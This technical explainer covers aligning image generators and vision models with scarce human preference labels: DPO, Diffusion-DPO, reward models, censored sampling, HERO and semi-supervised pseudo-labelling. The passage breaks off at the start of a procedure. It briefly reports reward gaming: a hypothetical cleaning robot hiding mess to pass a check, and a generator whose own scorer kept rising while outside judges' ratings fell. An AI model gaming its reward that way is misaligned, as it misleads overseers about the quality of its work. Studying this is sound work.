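# Aligning image models with few human labels: pseudo-labelling and self-supervised pretraining

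## What it means to align an image model with few human labels

An image model is either a generator, which turns a written prompt into a picture, or a vision model, which turns a picture into a vector of numbers that other programs can use to sort, search or compare. Aligning such a model means training it until its outputs agree with human judgement. The training data usually comes from people who look at two pictures and record which one they prefer. Each choice takes a few seconds, but generators produce millions of pictures and the web holds many more, so nobody will ever look at most of them.

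Much of the research on this problem uses one public dataset of people's choices between images, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a web app in which a user writes a prompt, sees two generated images and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. The app logged 968,965 choices from 6,394 people, an average of about 150 each. A second release, Pick-a-Pic v2, has become a standard training set. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 851,293 training pairs across 58,960 prompts after ties are dropped.

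Even this many labels would cover only a small share of the possible comparisons. If a generator made 100 images for each of those prompts, there would be 5.9 million images and about 292 million possible pairs, of which 851,293 is 0.3%. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) reports that a larger collection, HPDv3, has 1.17 million annotated pairs, which would still be only 0.4%. Labels also become outdated, because further training makes a generator's output drift away from the images that people judged. Pick-a-Pic's users chose between images from the generators of 2023. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) lists this drift among the field's open problems.

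### What counts as aligned

Aligning an image generator involves both what people prefer and what they permit. A generator trained on web images reproduces their patterns, which often differ from what users want in looks or faithfulness to the prompt. Preference data can correct some of this, but it is a poor guide to what a developer should allow. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the prompts in such datasets come from real users and include sexual content, bias and violence. The paper shows harmful images from a model trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2, and reports that training on a subset chosen partly for prompt quality cut harmful output for neutral prompts by more than half.

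A vision model is aligned when its measure of similarity matches human judgements. Most people shown photographs of a violin, a cello and a violin-coloured table would call the table the odd one out. A vision model converts each picture into a vector, and two pictures count as similar if their vectors are close together. If the violin's vector is closer to the table's than to the cello's, the model's ranking differs from most people's, and training can move the vectors to correct this.

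In both cases the human label is a comparison between images, and a person rarely has to put a number on anything.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models, a design that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) brought to high image quality in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The idea is to ruin images in a controlled way and train a network to undo the damage. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

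$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

This notation follows *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which corrects machine-made labels with a small human sample. The timestep $t$ runs from 0, where the image has no added noise, to $T$, where only noise remains. The network takes the noisy image $x_t$, the timestep and the prompt $c$, and predicts the added noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. Training lowers the squared error between this prediction and the true noise.

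To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in the image, removes part of that noise, and repeats until a clean image is left. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that the first steps determine the semantic structure of the scene and the last ones fill in texture.

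The squared error in denoising a picture also suggests how likely the network is to generate something like it, with a lower error roughly corresponding to a higher probability. The standard method for training diffusion models on preferences uses the error in place of this probability, which nobody can compute directly.

### From choices to a training loss

A record of choices becomes usable for training once there is a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every image $x$ has, for a given prompt $c$, a hidden score $r^*(c, x)$, and that the chance of a person preferring the winner $x^w$ to the loser $x^l$ depends only on the difference:

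$$p(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r^*(c, x^w) - r^*(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every image's score doesn't change these probabilities.

Giving each image a single score is a strong simplification. One image may have better composition than another but match the prompt less well, and the model must still combine both qualities into one number. Liu, Li and colleagues treat this simplification as the main source of contradictory labels in open datasets. Yang and colleagues found that the two images in most Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs have similar estimated scores. In many of these pairs, the images differ only in style, and another person could easily have chosen the other one.

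A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that learns to estimate the hidden score. Its loss is the negative log-probability, under Bradley-Terry, of the choices that people actually made:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(c, x^w) - r_\phi(c, x^l)\big)$$

Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model, PickScore, with a close variant in which a tie counts as half a choice for each image. They ran 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, less than one pass over the 583,747 training examples they had at the time. The run took under an hour on eight GPUs, so computing power was not the constraint. On prompts held out from training, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives partial credit around ties). The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know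 what the prompt's writer had in mind. The 68.0% therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to guess a stranger's wishes, and PickScore is "superhuman", as Kirstain and colleagues call it, only at that kind of guessing.

With a reward model in hand, a developer can train the generator $p_\theta$ to score well on it. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\, r_\phi(c, x) \; - \; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

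The second term penalises the generator for moving away from $p_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a generator tends to produce images that score highly but look bad.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind the method known as DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) give a compact derivation in *FestDPO*. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each image's probability under the reference model is multiplied by the exponential of its reward:

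$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r^*(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The term $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image, which no one can evaluate. But it is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the generator itself:

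$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)$$

DPO's inventors made it for language models, which can compute the probability of a text. A diffusion model cannot easily do the same for an image, because countless denoising paths lead to the same picture. Diffusion-DPO gets around this in stages. It writes the loss over whole paths, uses Jensen's inequality to replace that loss with an upper bound that needs only one randomly drawn timestep, and substitutes the noising process, which is cheap to run, for the model's own denoising path. The log-probabilities then turn into squared denoising errors. In the form that Kang and colleagues give, with the inner terms rearranged:

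$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\beta T \lambda(t)\, \big(r_t(x_0^w) - r_t(x_0^l)\big)\Big)$$

$$r_t(x_0) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is a weight that earlier implementations held constant. The quantity $r_t$ is positive when the model being trained denoises an image better than the frozen reference does. According to Liu, Shao and colleagues, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 is among the generators trained with this loss.

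### Diffusion-DPO as binary classification

Pham and colleagues rewrite the loss in a way that matters for everything to do with missing labels. Drop the words winner and loser and take the two images in any order, $x^0$ and $x^1$. Let $z = 1$ if the person preferred $x^1$ and $z = 0$ if they preferred $x^0$. Define the implicit margin

$$m_\theta = \beta T \lambda(t)\, \big(r_t(x^1) - r_t(x^0)\big)$$

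and the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\, \Big( z \log \sigma(m_\theta) + (1 - z) \log\big(1 - \sigma(m_\theta)\big) \Big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. To see that nothing has changed, note that $1 - \sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)$, so a pair with $z = 0$ contributes exactly what the earlier formula gives with the images swapped. The generator is now also a classifier of pairs. A positive margin means that it favours $x^1$, a negative one that it favours $x^0$, and the distance from zero serves as a measure of confidence. (Pham and colleagues use the name "implicit margin" for $\sigma(m_\theta)$, where the dividing line is one half instead of zero.)

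Suppose the reference model's squared error is 0.100 on image A and 0.110 on image B. After some training, the generator's errors are 0.098 and 0.111, so $r_t$ is 0.002 for A and −0.001 for B. With a multiplier $\beta T \lambda(t)$ of 1,000, the margin in A's favour is 3, which implies a 95% probability that a person prefers A. If the person did prefer A, the loss is about 0.05. If they preferred B, the loss is about 3.05, and the next update shifts the margin strongly towards B.

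Before training starts, the generator and its reference are the same network, so every $r_t$ and every margin is zero. The generator therefore cannot label pairs this way until it has received some supervision.

The margin between the same two images also depends on the timestep. It can differ between high noise, where the model determines layout, and low noise, where it determines texture. Kang and colleagues measured the average size of $r_t$ on Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs in ten bands of timesteps and found that it varied widely between bands.

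The loss also depends only on how much better the generator models the preferred image than the rejected one. The generator can therefore lower the loss by getting worse at both, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. Jiang and colleagues show the method's fragility with a small diffusion model and two-dimensional points drawn from eight clusters, half of them marked as preferred. Even in this simple setting, Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution, and with longer training it overfitted and lost variety. Having fewer human pairs makes such overfitting more likely.

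### Labelled set, unlabelled pool, pseudo-label

Once preference training is a classification problem, we can use the standard methods for classification with missing labels. The labelled set contains the images or pairs that people have judged, so $z$ is known. The unlabelled pool contains the remaining pairs, each with a prompt and two images but no $z$. A pseudo-label is a value $\hat z$ that a model supplies for an unlabelled pair and that training then uses as if a person had given it. This model, called the annotator model, may be a reward model, a general vision-language model, or an earlier copy of the generator. If it is an earlier copy of the generator, the pseudo-label comes from that copy's own margin, and the procedure is called self-training.

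Pseudo-labels were also useful in image generation outside preference data. *Dual pseudo training*, which the survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024) summarises, starts with a classifier that learns object categories from a few labelled photographs. The classifier assigns categories to the remaining photographs. A diffusion model then trains on all the photographs, conditioned on the assigned categories, and the images it generates are added to the classifier's training data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by category, this method gave competitive results with five human labels per category.

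Categories are an easier case than preferences. People seldom disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog, but annotators in the Pick-a-Pic study agreed with the users' own choices only about two thirds of the time. The classification loss treats a human label $z$ and a pseudo-label $\hat z$ the same way, so a wrong pseudo-label influences the generator as much as a correct one would. In self-training, a wrong pseudo-label can also make the model more confident in the same mistake, which is known as confirmation bias.

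### Three kinds of pretraining

An annotator model, or any other small model that learns from a few hundred human choices, needs to start from good image features, which pretraining supplies. Pretrained features differ in how much people contributed to them, though writers often call them all "unsupervised" or "label-free".

Self-supervised pretraining derives its training task from the images themselves, so it needs no outside labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced the best-known example, DINO. Two networks receive different views of one image, and the student network learns to predict the teacher network's output. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student, so it contains no human knowledge of categories, unlike a teacher that passes on preference labels. The resulting features can be used without retraining. *Facilitated machine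 learning for image-based fruit quality assessment* (2022) applied DINO networks to pictures of fruit in this way.

Image-text pretraining trains a model to match images with their captions. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and it scores a prompt and an image by taking the inner product of their vectors and multiplying it by a learned constant. SigLIP is a later model of the same family with a different loss. Neither needs preference labels, but both depend on sentences that people wrote, so they learn what people tend to mention about pictures, which is not the same as what people like. In the Pick-a-Pic test, a large version of CLIP without preference training predicted users' choices with 60.8% accuracy, four points above guessing. PickScore, the same model after training on human choices, scored almost ten points higher.

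Supervised pretraining uses human labels, usually from ImageNet, to teach a network to name the category of each photograph. A developer who builds on such a network may need few preference labels but still rely on a very large number of human category labels.

*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and related methods, compares how well networks' attention maps pick out objects. The score is the area shared by the attention map and the object, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. A DINO network scored 45.9%, and one trained on category labels scored 27.3%. This is evidence that the training task affects which properties of an image are easy to read from a network's features. Outlining an object is a different task from choosing a favourite image, though, so the result is not evidence that DINO features predict human preference better.

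### Where the idea entered alignment research

Alignment researchers began working on the problem of scarce human judgement before image generators worked well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses it under the name "scalable oversight", using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no one can spend hours on each training example. Training therefore has to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by sweeping the mess under the rug.

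The paper proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The simplest baseline ignores the unlabelled episodes and learns slowly. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label. The first approach suggested is to train a model to predict the reward, use it to estimate the reward of unlabelled episodes, and give less weight to less confident estimates. In present terms, this is an annotator model with weighted pseudo-labels. The paper also suggested letting the agent request labels where they would help most. As a first experiment, it proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task and measuring how much this slows learning.

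The term has since changed in meaning. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, gives two reasons for scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour is difficult to evaluate. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) focuses on the second, defining the field as supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. For image models, the main problem is expense. Almost anyone can say which of two pictures they prefer, but people would have to make hundreds of millions of these comparisons.

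The 2016 proposal can be applied to images in several steps. People first judge and label a small set of images. A pretrained network turns those images into features, and a small model learns the human criterion from the features and labels. That model, or the generator's own margin, then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled pool. The generator or vision model is then trained on both the human labels and the pseudo-labels, after which it generates or processes new images that no person has judged yet.

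## Learning a human criterion on top of pretrained image features

A pretrained network turns a picture into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. If some combination of those numbers already rises with the quality that people care about, a small labelled set may be enough to find that combination. Otherwise, training has to change the network itself, which usually takes more labels.

### A linear head on frozen features

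Let $f(c, x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$ for prompt $c$ (a network without text input ignores $c$). A linear head is a vector of weights $w$ of the same length, and it scores the image with the inner product $w \cdot f(c, x)$. Freezing the features means that training changes $w$ and leaves $f$ alone. For a preference pair, the Bradley-Terry model then gives

$$p(z = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta), \qquad \Delta = f(c, x^1) - f(c, x^0)$$

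This is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. The direction of $w$ decides which image wins, and its length decides how confident the prediction is. Each labelled pair moves the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(z - \sigma(w \cdot \Delta)\big)\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. A pair therefore only provides information about the features in which its two images differ.

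Suppose the aim is to detect watermarks. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 pixel values, and no fixed weighting of them will detect a mark that can be light or dark and appear anywhere. ResNet18, a small vision network, reduces the picture to 512 features. If one direction in this feature space, meaning one weighting of the features, corresponds to overlaid text, a few dozen labelled examples may be enough to find it. But when there are fewer examples than weights, many directions fit the examples perfectly, and some of them will fail on new pictures. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which favours directions in which the features vary a lot.

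The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor rates how attractive a picture looks, using a small head of this kind on CLIP features. AligNet, a method for vision models, uses human similarity judgements to fit a linear map of the feature space rather than a single direction.

Fine-tuning the backbone uses the same labels to change $f$ as well. This can create features that pretraining did not supply, but training millions of weights on a small labelled set risks overfitting. LoRA is a compromise. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed, adds a scaled product of two thin matrices to get $W + \alpha BA$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2% as many.

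A head trained on frozen features cannot recover information those features lack. Two images with the same feature vector get the same score, whatever the head's weights and however many labels it is trained on. Some information is lost by design. DINO is trained to match differently cropped and recoloured views of an image, so its features may hold little about the exact colours a person likes. A linear head also cannot represent criteria that are nonlinear in the features. For example, if one feature measures brightness and people like medium brightness best, no single weight on that feature can express that preference.

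How much this matters depends on the task, as Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, found when they put linear heads on frozen CLIP and on DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday categories, the DINOv2 head reached 91.7% accuracy. Counting the objects in computer-drawn scenes was much harder. With 20 labelled pictures for each of eight possible counts, the head reached 30.5%, where guessing gives about 12.5%. Training on the same number of labels with a changeable backbone gave these accuracies:

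| Counting task, 160 labels | Frozen backbone, linear head | LoRA | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.1% | 50.8% | 29.6% |
| DINOv2 | 30.5% | 61.7% | 26.9% |

A linear head evidently cannot extract the count from the frozen features. Training every weight on 160 examples did no better, probably because of overfitting, but LoRA doubled the accuracy with DINOv2. A developer with few labels therefore has to choose both a backbone and how much of it to change.

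### Three minutes of labelling

An early demonstration that a generator needs very few labels for some purposes comes from Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*. They left the generator untouched and trained only a small scorer that tells acceptable images from unacceptable ones. Let $p(x)$ be the generator's distribution over images and $r(x)$ the probability that a person would accept $x$. The aim is to sample from

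$$p_{\text{censor}}(x) \propto p(x)\, r(x)$$

Suppose 11.4% of a generator's images are bad, and the scorer gives 0.05 to each bad image and 0.95 to each good one. The share of bad images under the new distribution is $0.114 \times 0.05$ divided by $0.114 \times 0.05 + 0.886 \times 0.95$, or about 0.7%. The good images keep their relative frequencies, so the method makes bad images rarer without improving the good ones.

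A generator of church pictures produced stock-photo watermarks in 11.4% of its images. A person labelled images until they had found 30 with watermarks, which took about three minutes. At a rate of 11.4%, finding 30 means looking at roughly 260 images, so the labelling was quick mainly because each image was easy to judge.

Because good examples outnumbered bad ones, Yoon and colleagues trained five scorers, each on all 30 bad images and its own random draw of 30 good ones. The final score is the product of the five outputs, so one low output is enough to lower it sharply. If all five outputs are 0.9, the product is 0.59, but if one of them is 0.1 instead, the product is 0.07. The training loss also weighted mistakes on good images a tenth as heavily as mistakes on bad ones.

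The scorer affects the picture while the generator is still making it. At each denoising step, the sampling program estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, and then shifts the predicted noise so that the estimate's score rises:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \omega\, \sigma_t\, \nabla_{x_t} \log r(\hat{x}_0)$$

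The number $\omega$ sets the strength of the push and was 2 for the church pictures. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this version, whose scorer was trained only on clean images, is not mathematically guaranteed to reach the target distribution.

It still worked well. A single scorer cut the share of watermarked images from 11.4% to 3.02%. One scorer trained on the combined data of all five did slightly worse, at 3.84%, even though that data included about 150 good images instead of 30. The ensemble cut the share to 1.36%, and to 0.76% when the program also added some noise back and repeated each denoising step several times.

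Another test shows the value of labelling in rounds. In an ImageNet generator's pictures of the tench, a fish, 68.6% included a human face, because people photograph themselves with their catch. Yoon and colleagues labelled 10 bad and 10 good images, trained a scorer, and used it to guide the generation of new images. They then labelled 10 of each from the new batch, so the new bad examples were faces the first scorer had missed. The share of faces fell to 17.8%, 7.5% and 2.2% over three rounds, and to 1.0% with the extra sampling tricks. Collecting the same number of labels all at once left it at 6.8%. This scorer started from random weights, so the gain came from the choice of images to label, not from pretraining.

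Each church scorer was a ResNet18 with supervised pretraining on ImageNet, where it had learned a thousand categories from more than a million human labels. Yoon and colleagues then trained all the layers, which they report, without giving numbers, worked better than training only the last ones. Their result is therefore evidence that starting from a pretrained model saves labels, but it doesn't support keeping the features frozen.

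The tasks also involved unusually clear-cut human judgements. The hardest was to remove "broken" bedrooms, such as ones with bent walls or shapeless beds, and it took about 900 labels and 15 minutes to reduce their share from 12.6% to 1.36%. The researchers did the labelling themselves. They also point out that measuring the results took thousands of human labels, against tens for training. Checking whether a scorer trained on few labels works therefore still requires many labels.

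### A representation learned from feedback

Filtering can only keep the good images a generator already makes, so a generator that rarely makes them needs training. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on feedback a person gave during training. In each round, the generator makes 64 or 128 images for one prompt. The person marks each image as good or bad and picks one good image as the best.

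Good-or-bad labels say nothing about how good an image is, so HERO converts them into a graded score. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, called a latent, which it later decodes into pixels. A small network $E$ maps each latent $h$ to a new vector and trains on triplets of the best image, another good one and a bad one. In slightly simplified form, with $S$ for cosine similarity, the loss is

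$$\max\big(0,\; S(E(h_{\text{best}}), E(h_{\text{bad}})) - S(E(h_{\text{best}}), E(h_{\text{good}})) + 0.5\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the good image's similarity to the best image exceeds the bad image's by at least 0.5. The formula in the paper has the two similarities in the opposite order, which would be right for distances. The reward for any image in the round is its similarity to the best one, $S(E(h), E(h_{\text{best}}))$. A reinforcement-learning method called DDPO raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to high-reward images. The next round starts from random noise close to the noise that produced the best and good images, so more of the new images are worth judging.

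The first test used the prompt "1 hand", since generators of that period often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. The original model produced a normal hand 11.9% of the time, and HERO raised this to 34.2% with 1,152 labels. The claim that HERO is four times as efficient is based on a comparison with an earlier method, D3PO, which reached 33.3% with about 5,000 labels. However, Hiranaka and colleagues took that figure from the D3PO paper, so different people judged the two sets of hands.

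Four other tasks used 512 labels each. The success rate rose from 35.4% to 80.7% for "photo of one blue rose in a vase", from 42.2% to 75.0% for a black cat inside a cardboard box, and from 41.2% to 99.5% for mountains seen from a train window. For the mountains, though, asking GPT-4 to write a better prompt was enough to reach 93.8%. Each of the three people who gave feedback also judged the final images from the model they had trained. That suits a method meant to fit one person's wishes, but it doesn't show that other people would agree with their judgments.

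Hiranaka and colleagues checked what each part contributed on a fifth prompt, for narcissus flowers reflected in a spring:

- Similarity to the best image in the learned space gave 91% success, and similarity to the average of all good images gave 82%.
- Similarity to the average in the raw latents, without the learned network, gave 76%.
- A plain reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones gave 78%.

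The increase from 76% to 82% is the fairest measure of the learned representation, because both variants compare images with the average. Each figure is based on 200 images, so a six-point gap is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. The nine-point gain from using the best image is more convincing.

HERO starts from latents, which are designed to compress images, not to separate good ones from bad, and it fits a new representation for each prompt. Five hundred labels per prompt is little work for one user but a lot for a developer who serves thousands of prompts. Some of the learning carries over to other prompts. A model trained on a single suggestive prompt to avoid nudity produced safe images 87.0% of the time on 14 other risky prompts, up from 57.5%.

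### Scoring images with a generator's own features

The layers of a large generator's denoising network also compute much richer features than its latents. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses those features to predict human preferences. It builds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose denoising network has 38 layers and about 8 billion weights. To score a finished picture, the program encodes it as a latent and adds 0.5% noise, because the network has learned to process noisy inputs. It then runs the latent and the prompt through the network once. At each of four layers, it averages the vectors for all parts of the picture. It joins the four averages into one vector, which a small multi-layer head turns into a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs.

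The main version trains the whole denoising network on the labels, while another version keeps the network frozen and trains only the head, which has about 10 million weights. The accuracies below show how often each model correctly predicts which of two images people preferred, on four public benchmarks. HPSv3 is a reward model built on a general vision-language model and trained on the same mixture of data. PickScore and CLIP are the models from the Pick-a-Pic study.

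| Scorer | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| DiT-Reward, frozen backbone | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| DiT-Reward, adapted backbone | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

Yang, Ma and colleagues conclude that a small head can extract substantial preference information from the frozen network. The HPD results support this. On HPDv3, the frozen version beats PickScore, whose backbone was fully adapted, though to older images. But on ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic, a head trained on a very large set of preference pairs does no better than CLIP does with none. Since many Pick-a-Pic pairs are close calls, the frozen features may capture coarse differences in quality and miss finer ones. Adapting the backbone adds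 5.3 to 9.5 points.

Model size matters about as much as freezing does. A fully adapted version of the 2.5-billion-weight Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 57.9%, 60.9%, 79.7% and 71.5% on the four benchmarks, close to the frozen 8-billion-weight network on each. Accuracy also depends on which layer the head reads. When heads were tested on single layers, one on the first layer predicted 58.7% of people's choices and one on layer 24 predicted 72.0%, but accuracy fell again in the final layers. Reading features only from the end of a generator would therefore miss some useful information.

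These results don't show how many labels the features save, because both versions trained on the full data mixture, including HPDv3's pairs. A test with a few hundred pairs would be more relevant to developers with small budgets. The frozen version might compare better in that test, since adapting 8 billion weights to so few examples risks overfitting.

Yang, Ma and colleagues then used the adapted scorer, DiT-Reward, as the reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the generator it came from. GPT-5, as an outside judge, gave the images an average of 7.41 out of 10 over the run, a small improvement on the generator's 7.29 before this training. A run with HPSv3 as the reward averaged 7.18. In the DiT-Reward run, the scorer's own ratings kept rising after the outside judges' ratings had peaked. By about step 1,020, both runs showed visible faults, such as rigid frontal faces and invented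 details.

### How much the unlabelled pool adds

All the methods so far learn from images that people have judged. Semi-supervised methods also train on the unlabelled pool, and researchers developed most of them for networks that started from random weights. Such a network has to use the pool to learn features as well as the boundaries between categories. A pretrained backbone already has the features, so it has less to gain from the pool.

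Zhang and colleagues tested this on six classification datasets, covering textures, scenes, satellite pictures, eye disease, object counts and distances to vehicles. Each image has a correct answer, and none of the tasks involves preferences. They used two label budgets per dataset, which gave 12 settings with between 1 and 80 labelled images per category. They chose datasets on which linear heads on frozen features do poorly, so that there was room to improve.

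Zhang and colleagues compared training on the labelled set alone with four semi-supervised methods. The simplest, FixMatch, has the model label a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the model is confident enough, it then trains to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. SoftMatch replaces the fixed confidence threshold with a weight that increases gradually with confidence. Settings such as the learning rate can determine which method does best, but tuning them on extra labelled images would in effect enlarge the labelled set. They therefore tuned every method with measures that need no labels.

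Training all of CLIP's weights on the labelled set alone gave an average accuracy of 47.4%, while the four existing semi-supervised methods ranged from 19.5% to 46.3%. Light fine-tuning, with LoRA or a similar method called AdaptFormer, raised most of the results, but training on the labelled set alone remained hard to beat. The table shows average accuracy over the 12 settings. It includes only SoftMatch from the four existing methods because SoftMatch had the highest average of the four in each row.

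| Backbone and fine-tuning | Labels only | SoftMatch | Own pseudo-labels | Averaged over fine-tuning methods | Averaged over backbones too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 59.7% | 54.7% | 59.3% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5% | 56.3% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 56.7% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 58.0% | 61.5% |

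With DINOv2, training on the unlabelled pool lowered average accuracy under all four existing methods. CLIP with LoRA was the clearest exception, where SoftMatch raised the average by four points. Individual results varied much more than these averages. SoftMatch raised accuracy on satellite pictures from 59.5% to 78.7% with CLIP, LoRA and one label per category, but cut accuracy on vehicle distances from 71.7% to 27.9% with DINOv2, LoRA and ten labels per category.

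The last three columns show the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. They fine-tune several models on the labelled set, and each model $k$ assigns one category $\hat y_k$ to every unlabelled image. The pseudo-label is the share of models that chose each category:

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{onehot}(\hat y_k)$$

If three of four models predict "forest" and one predicts "river", the pseudo-label is 75% forest and 25% river. A fresh copy of the pretrained backbone then trains once on all the pseudo-labels, with no confidence threshold. Counting whole votes worked better than averaging the models' probabilities, because CLIP and DINOv2 tend to differ in confidence and the more confident model would dominate the average.

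A model trained on its own pseudo-labels did between 3.1 points worse and 1.2 points better than with human labels alone. Combining two fine-tuning methods on one backbone helped in every row, and adding the second backbone helped further. CLIP and DINOv2 were pretrained on different data and tasks, so they make different mistakes, and voting removes some of them. Voting can also remove correct answers. On the vehicle distances with ten labels per category, DINOv2 with LoRA scored 63.7% with the combined pseudo-labels, eight points below labels alone, presumably because the weaker models outvoted the better one. On one dataset, trials with up to six models showed diminishing returns, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using two to four.

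*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) tries to get more out of unreliable pseudo-labels without extra backbones. It keeps the backbone frozen and attaches three separate LoRA modules to it. Images whose pseudo-label has a confidence of at least 0.7 train the first module in the ordinary way. Those between 0.3 and 0.7 train the second, which only has to match the model's full spread of probabilities. Those below 0.3 train the third, which learns to avoid the top guess. After training, only the first module classifies new images, so the other two mainly serve to keep doubtful labels away from it.

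The improvement is small. With two labels for each of the 101 kinds of dish in Food-101, the three modules reached 88.4%, compared with 87.3% for one module of the usual size and 87.7% for one with as many weights as the three together. Repeated runs varied by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The sorting relies on the model's confidence, and Liu, Fang and colleagues warn that it may go wrong when that confidence is poorly calibrated.

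On that same Food-101 task, training on only the labelled set gave 61.6%, so the unlabelled pool added more than 25 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it added 16.6 points with four labels per category and 2.2 points with 100. These gains seem to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, but those results come from harder datasets. Zhang and colleagues set aside Food-101 and CIFAR-100 as too easy because linear heads on frozen features already do well on them. When the features group images into tight clusters, one or two labels can identify a cluster's category, and the unlabelled images show how far the cluster extends. When the features don't separate the categories, many pseudo-labels are wrong and training on the pool spreads the errors. Differences in how carefully each group tuned the labels-only baseline may also explain part of the gap between their results.

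Preferences lack that cluster structure. When two images are drawn at random for one prompt, their order is arbitrary, so a difference $\Delta$ between their feature vectors is as likely as $-\Delta$. Such differences are always densest around zero, which lies on a linear head's boundary, $w \cdot \Delta = 0$. Unlabelled pairs are therefore most common where the head is least certain, and their distribution fits $w$ and $-w$ equally well. It may indicate which features vary, but which direction people prefer has to come from human labels or from an annotator model that has learned it elsewhere.

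## Pseudo-labels for human preferences between images

Self-training takes the direction of people's preferences from the labelled set and tries to extend it to the pool. For preference pairs, the basic procedure is:

1. Train a model on the pairs that people have judged.
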